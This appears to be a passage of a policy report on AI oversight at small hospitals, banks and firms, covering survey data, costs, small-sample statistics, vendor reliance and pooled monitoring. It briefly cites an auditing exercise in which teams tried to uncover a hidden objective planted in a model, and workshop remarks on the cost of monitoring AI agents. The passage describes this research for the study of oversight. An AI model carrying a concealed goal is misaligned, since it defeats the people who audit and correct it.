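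Late standards are a good reason to postpone detailed requirements on accuracy and robustness, but a weaker reason to postpone duties that a company can carry out without them, such as telling applicants about the tool, keeping existing logs for six months, or suspending a tool that appears to discriminate. They also do not explain why private companies can keep using an exempt tool indefinitely. A better argument for the exemption is that applying new design rules to old products could force companies to withdraw tools that work well, but a final deadline like the one for public authorities would have given them time to adapt.

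## Small hospitals, banks and firms: what limits their oversight

Most of the practices described so far come from large organisations such as Stanford Health Care, global banks and Microsoft. Smaller organisations use many of the same kinds of AI system with fewer staff, less money and much less data. The effect of size is easiest to see in US hospitals, because the American Hospital Association surveys them every year about their technology.

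### What hospitals report

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2024 survey for the US health department and found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic record system. The figure was 86% for hospitals in a larger system and 37% for independent ones. The table shows how many hospitals of each type used predictive AI, and how many of those users checked all or most of their models.

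| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Checks accuracy | Checks for bias | Evaluates or monitors after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100–399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
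| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Belonging to a hospital system seems to matter more than size. The largest hospitals are 12 percentage points more likely than the smallest to monitor their models, but system members are 24 points more likely to do so than independent hospitals. The gap in accuracy checks also grew between 2023 and 2024, as the share of system members that checked most of their models rose from 66% to 76% and the share of independent hospitals that did so fell from 44% to 41%.

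Part of this gap may come from the survey's wording. It asked whether anyone had evaluated the models with data from "your hospital or health system", so a 30-bed hospital could answer yes if its parent health system had tested the model mainly on patients at a 900-bed hospital in another city.

Independent hospitals are less likely than system members to use predictive AI without monitoring most of their models, because so few of them use it at all. If 37% use it and 38% of those monitor most of their models, about 23% of all independent hospitals use it without monitoring most of their models. The same calculation gives about 33% for system members.

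The for-profit figures need particular care because all three are nearly the same, which would happen if a few chains had each given one answer for all their hospitals. For-profit hospitals may also be less inclined to answer surveys. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* analysed a separate survey in which 25% of for-profit hospitals not owned by private equity answered any question about AI adoption, compared with 58% of non-profit and government hospitals.

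### Why one analysis finds 79% and another 53%

Chang and colleagues report that 79% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored it after launch. Using the same survey, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) put the figure at 53% in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. The higher figure includes hospitals that monitored only a few of their models, while the lower one includes only those that monitored most or all of them.

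On the stricter measure, Chang and colleagues found 58%. Everson and colleagues found that 47% of users carried out all three kinds of check on most of their models, and that 33% carried out none of them on most. The 47% is probably lower than Chang and colleagues' figure because Everson and colleagues also counted hospitals whose models run outside the record system.

Even 53% may be too high as an estimate of continuous monitoring. The survey asked about "evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that tested a model once, a month after launch, could answer yes. About half of hospitals did not respond. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* that non-respondents were more often small, rural and independent. All three analyses gave more weight to respondents that resembled the non-respondents, but this can't correct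 for unmeasured differences. For example, a small hospital with an enthusiastic IT manager may be more likely both to answer the survey and to monitor its models.

Evidence on profit margins is weaker. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that larger and more profitable hospitals were more likely to check for bias. It is not fully reliable on this subject, because Huang and colleagues found a difference between users of different record systems and the review attributes it to hospital size. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* similarly reports that, in the 2023 survey, rural hospitals and those in deprived areas evaluated their models less often than well-resourced systems.

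Hospitals have a fast-growing amount of AI to oversee. In the 2025 survey, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The most common use was drafting clinical notes from recordings of appointments. The study measures adoption rather than monitoring, so the 2024 figures remain the better guide to oversight.

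Critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but no less likely to use generative AI, which is harder for them to check. A hospital can compare a sepsis alert with what happened to the patient, but someone has to read an AI-drafted note, and ideally listen to the recording it is based on, to know whether it is right.

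### Money and staff

Large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their IT quality or safety budget on AI governance in 2026, compared with 2.3% at small hospitals. These figures come from a survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research, a market research firm, as reported by Advisory Board (2025). They are a rough guide at best, because the survey was small and the figures are plans for only one part of the budget.

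The gap in dollars is probably much wider than the gap in percentages, because small hospitals have smaller budgets. Suppose a large system has $5 million for IT quality and safety, and a small hospital has $300,000. At the median shares, the large system would spend $340,000 on AI governance, perhaps enough for two specialists. The small hospital would spend $6,900, which might pay a consultant for a week.

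Much of the cost of monitoring is also fixed. Whatever the hospital's size, someone has to define the outcome, write the queries, set the thresholds and investigate alarms. If this takes half of one specialist's time, at a cost of $75,000 a year for that half, it costs 75 cents per stay at a hospital with 100,000 stays a year and $50 per stay at one with 1,500.

Red teaming has a similar cost structure. Microsoft's team spent six weeks on its first tests of Phi-3. If a small software firm hired two testers for that long at a hypothetical $1,000 a day each, it would pay $60,000, whether its product had 200 customers or 200,000.

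*Paying for clinical AI* argues that hospitals should budget for engineering, validation, monitoring and oversight as well as the vendor's bill, and recalculate the total regularly. A small hospital that compares only vendors' prices could buy a tool it can afford to run but not to check. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* adds that treating monitoring as general IT overhead can make it hard to tell whether existing staff have time for it without neglecting other services.

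The workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST suggest that the same two barriers exist across many industries. Attendees mentioned the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", especially when people have to check the outputs or when an AI agent works through a long task. Some thought that organisations would avoid monitoring unless it became cheaper. The document also cites a prediction of a "monitorability tax", in which developers may have to accept agents that are slightly weaker or cost more to run to be able to monitor them.

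Attendees also found it hard to hire qualified experts and train existing staff. One warned that an organisation without enough expertise could develop "blind spots and overconfidence", because nobody there would know what to measure. None of these comments included a dollar figure, and Rao and colleagues did not separate small organisations from large ones. They cite a similar shortage of expertise in US federal agencies, so large organisations can have this problem too.

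In rural health care, poor data and small amounts of data may be more common obstacles than a lack of money or staff. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published studies, found that researchers named these two data problems most often, followed by a lack of data science expertise. The ranking is based on difficulties researchers mentioned in their papers, so hospital managers might rank them differently.

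### Access to the model and bargaining power

Even a well-funded hospital can lack the information it needs. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. Most customers also lack this access. A hospital that doesn't know which patients' data a vendor used to train a model can't tell how much its own patients differ from them.

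Small organisations depend more on vendors because they build less themselves. Chang and colleagues found that 55% of system-member hospitals with predictive AI used some models they had developed in-house, compared with 23% of independent hospitals. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. The rise may partly reflect how people completed the survey, but a hospital that doesn't know who developed a model can't ask the developer for test results or report a fault to it.

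Bargaining power affects what a vendor will disclose. A 50-hospital system can make a large contract conditional on advance notice of updates. An independent hospital, a community bank or a 20-person firm usually has to accept the standard terms, and changing vendor may mean replacing the software the rest of the organisation runs on. Everson and colleagues suggest that a handful of record-system vendors may be able to influence competition between health AI companies. Of the leading vendor's customers, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other vendors' customers, so a hospital's choice of AI may depend on a software contract it signed years earlier.

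Generative AI gives hospitals more vendors to choose from and more to oversee. Richwine and colleagues found that 85% of hospitals with generative AI used tools from companies other than their record-system vendor. Each of those companies can change its product on its own schedule.

### Fifty cases of sepsis

Having few cases limits a small hospital's oversight even if it has money, specialists and a cooperative vendor. In the study of Epic's sepsis model by Wong and colleagues, the University of Michigan's hospital had 1,345 sepsis cases in four months. A hospital with 1,500 stays a year and the study's average sepsis rate of 3.3% would have about 50 cases a year.

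Suppose the model flags 60% of the cases at both hospitals. The margin of error for a measured share p among n cases, at 95% confidence, is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

- **With 1,345 cases:** 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/1,345) = 2.6 percentage points
- **With 50 cases:** 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 14 percentage points

Michigan can therefore be fairly confident that the true sensitivity is between 57% and 63%. After waiting three times as long, the small hospital can narrow its estimate only to between about 46% and 74%.

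If the true sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%, the small hospital would expect its model to catch 25 of 50 cases a year instead of 30. An alarm set to go off at 23 or fewer would seldom be triggered by chance alone, but it would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the decline in a given year. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital needs about 190 cases, which would take almost four years to collect. Michigan would collect that many in under three weeks.

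Statisticians recommend similar numbers for testing a model on new patients. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on repeated samples of different sizes from a large dataset. They concluded that a test needs at least 100 patients who have the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* finds such rules of thumb less reliable than a simulation for the particular model, so a hospital should treat 200 as a starting point.

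Collecting cases for longer doesn't work well for an adaptive AI system. Over four years the vendor may release a new version, the laboratory may change its tests, and doctors may adopt a new definition of sepsis. The hospital's 200 cases would then be spread over several systems, and the average would not accurately describe any of them.

A small hospital can pay for a more careful review of each sepsis case, but it can't increase the number of cases. Better statistical methods don't remove this limit. Dolin and colleagues propose tests that need fewer outcome labels, which would save time at a hospital with thousands of unreviewed cases, but a hospital with only 50 could label them all and still not have enough.

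### The same arithmetic in a bank and a shop

A community bank that makes 400 personal loans a year, with a default rate of 4%, expects 16 defaults. If borrowers default independently of each other, chance alone could produce anything from about 8 to 24. If the true rate rises to 6%, the bank expects 24 defaults, which is still within that range. It would need about 850 loans, or just over two years of lending, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. It must then wait another 12 months to learn whether the last borrowers repaid.

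The latest US guidance on bank models is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so examiners may expect less formal validation from this one. But eight more defaults a year, at $5,000 each, would still cost the bank $40,000.

Checks for discrimination need even more data, because they divide the cases into groups. In the earlier example of a recruitment tool, the share of qualified applicants over 50 who reached the shortlist fell from 40% to 15%. A large retailer could detect this fall. A small shop with six such applicants would expect the number shortlisted to fall from two or three to about one. Even if the tool had not changed, one or none of the six would reach the shortlist nearly a quarter of the time. The shop therefore can't tell from its figures whether a low number is due to discrimination or chance, and neither can an applicant who asks for them.

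### Checks that work with small numbers

A small hospital can still detect large faults that show up in every patient's data. Suppose 95% of its patients normally have a blood count in the record. If the laboratory connection fails, the next five patients will have no blood count. Without a fault, the chance of that is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. With four stays a day, the hospital could find the problem by the second day. An IT technician could set up the check without knowing much about prediction models.

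Counting alerts per patient and checking a hosted language model for unannounced changes also cost little. A small organisation can use the results to decide when to ask its vendor for an explanation, although they don't show whether the model's predictions are correct.

Small organisations also have few enough cases to read every one. If the sepsis model misses 20 of 50 patients in a year, a doctor can read those 20 records in ten hours, at half an hour each. The doctor might find that six of the patients came from a nursing home whose test results never reached the model. A large hospital, where nobody has time to read all the records, would probably not see this in a table of averages. The review can't measure a gradual decline, but it can find causes of missed cases that the hospital can fix.

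### Whether small users can rely on the vendor

The case for leaving most of the monitoring to the vendor is fairly strong. A vendor can employ specialists and spread their cost over hundreds of customers. It may also be able to combine those customers' data, and it knows when it has changed the model. A hospital with 50 sepsis cases could reasonably conclude that the vendor's evidence is better than any it could produce itself.

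But that evidence has to apply to the hospital's own patients. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction models. They compared the results with the AUROCs that Epic had reported, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Epic's figure | Average in outside studies | Range across outside results |
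|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Epic's performance figure for the deterioration model was accurate on average. For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models, the entire range Epic reported was higher than the range for the average from outside evaluations. Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, so some loss of performance at other hospitals is not surprising.

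The comparison is somewhat unfair to Epic, because several outside studies covered unusual groups. The lowest readmission figure, 0.51, came from patients receiving antibiotics outside hospital, and two of the three end-of-life studies included only people with cancer. The sepsis results are harder to explain this way, because nine of the eleven came from a single study of general hospital patients at nine hospitals. Those nine results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

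That study also shows that a small hospital can't tell from the vendor's average alone whether its own results will be better or worse. The model did worst at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients, and best at two where it was below 5%. A hospital with few very sick patients might get better results than the average suggests.

Adapting a model to local patients can reduce these differences, but it requires data that small hospitals lack. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection* describes a model for infections after surgery. The model improved significantly at two university hospitals after researchers updated it with local data. The update required many patient records, a lot of manual work to collect and clean them, and separate monitoring at each site.

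Vendors also don't always monitor their products. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment. A vendor may monitor without such a plan, but its customers would struggle to find out what it checks.

Small users can reasonably rely on a vendor for problems that affect all its customers, provided the vendor looks for them and publishes the results. They can't rely on it for problems that arise from their own patients, data connections or ways of working. They could fairly ask the vendor for results from customers of similar size with similar patients, rather than one average for everyone.

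### Pooling cases from many hospitals

The most direct remedy for small numbers is to pool data. If 100 hospitals that each have 50 sepsis cases a year combine their results, they have 5,000 cases a year, and the margin of error falls from 14 percentage points for one hospital to 1.4 for the group. If a faulty update lowers sensitivity from 60% to 50% at all of them, the group will have the 190 cases it needs to detect the drop within about two weeks, while a single hospital would need almost four years.

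Harm that is very hard to notice at one hospital can be large in total. A fall of 10 points means five more missed cases a year at each hospital and 500 across the group.

Hospitals can pool their results without sharing patient records. Wong and colleagues did this by analysing each of four health systems separately and combining only the results. But all four had staff who could carry out the analysis. Small hospitals would need someone to write the analysis for them, and they would have to agree on one definition of sepsis.

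Pooling data across hospitals can hide a fault at one of them. If sensitivity falls by 10 points at one of 100 hospitals, the group's average falls by only 0.1 points, which is too little to notice.

A technique from the measurement of hospital quality offers a partial solution. It combines each hospital's result with the group average, giving the hospital's own result more weight when it has more cases:

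estimate = w × local result + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w is V/(V + S), where V is the variance of true performance between hospitals and S is the variance due to chance at this hospital. Suppose the group's average sensitivity is 60%, true sensitivity typically varies between hospitals by about 8 percentage points, and one hospital measures 40%.

- **With 50 cases,** V is 64 and S is about 48, so w is 0.57 and the estimate is 49%.
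- **With 10 cases,** S is about 240, so w is 0.21 and the estimate is 56%.

The first hospital has good reason to investigate, but the second has too little evidence to conclude much, and its estimate stays close to the average. *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome*, a study of sepsis care in German hospitals, cites research showing that estimates of this kind predict a hospital's future results better than the standard method. But the smaller a hospital is, the more its estimate hides a real problem.

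*Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* also suggests how many cases a useful comparison may require. Across 28 measures at 4,452 US hospitals, more reliable measures led to more reproducible rankings only when the researchers excluded hospitals with fewer than 500 cases. Both studies concern the quality of care, so they support the statistical reasoning but do not show that pooled monitoring of AI improves patients' outcomes.

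### Shared experts, free tools and lighter rules

Small organisations can also share specialists, as hospital systems already do. The best evidence for this approach is the higher monitoring rate among system members. But members may also differ from independent hospitals in wealth, choice of software or other ways, and the monitoring figures don't adjust for this. Chen and Yan (2026), in *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, adjusted for size, ownership, location and other factors in the 2025 survey and still found that system members were much more likely to use AI. Their study covers use rather than monitoring, and they conclude only that shared expertise and infrastructure for poorer hospitals "merit evaluation".

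Several organisations have begun to offer such support:

- The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, a service for monitoring how imaging tools perform in practice, and a separate quality programme for radiology departments, according to *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*.
- Researchers in Minnesota have set up a statewide hub to study what health systems need and collect resources for them, as Nong, Schulte and colleagues describe in *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference*.
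- The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI in June 2026. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that its standards cover monitoring, governance and staff training.

These programmes address real needs, but their existence is not evidence that they prevent harm. The radiology service looks the most promising for small departments because it deals with the performance of particular tools. Certification can give a hospital a reason to appoint someone to monitor its models, but it can also add paperwork for an overworked IT manager. It also does not give a hospital with 50 sepsis cases any more cases on which to check a model.

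Free software lowers the cost of getting started. Microsoft gives away its red teaming tools, and Rao and colleagues describe a growing market of monitoring products, some of them open-source. One workshop attendee asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, which matters to small buyers because they can't test them all. Software can calculate a drift score every night at almost no cost, but a person still has to decide what a high score means and what to do about it. A small firm without such a person might be better off with three simple checks than with a free dashboard that runs forty checks.

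Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, could give a small vendor expert advice that it couldn't otherwise afford. Their main limitation for adaptive AI systems is that the supervision ends. A recruitment tool may behave well during a six-month trial and then change when the vendor retrains it, so the vendor needs to leave the sandbox with a monitoring plan it can carry out alone.

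Lighter rules, such as the EU's simplified documents and lower maximum fines for smaller companies, are worthwhile if they free staff to check the system instead of filling in forms. But they don't provide specialists, access to the vendor's model or more cases. They can also weaken a small customer's position, because a vendor that no longer has to prepare detailed test results for a regulator may not prepare them for a hospital or a shop.
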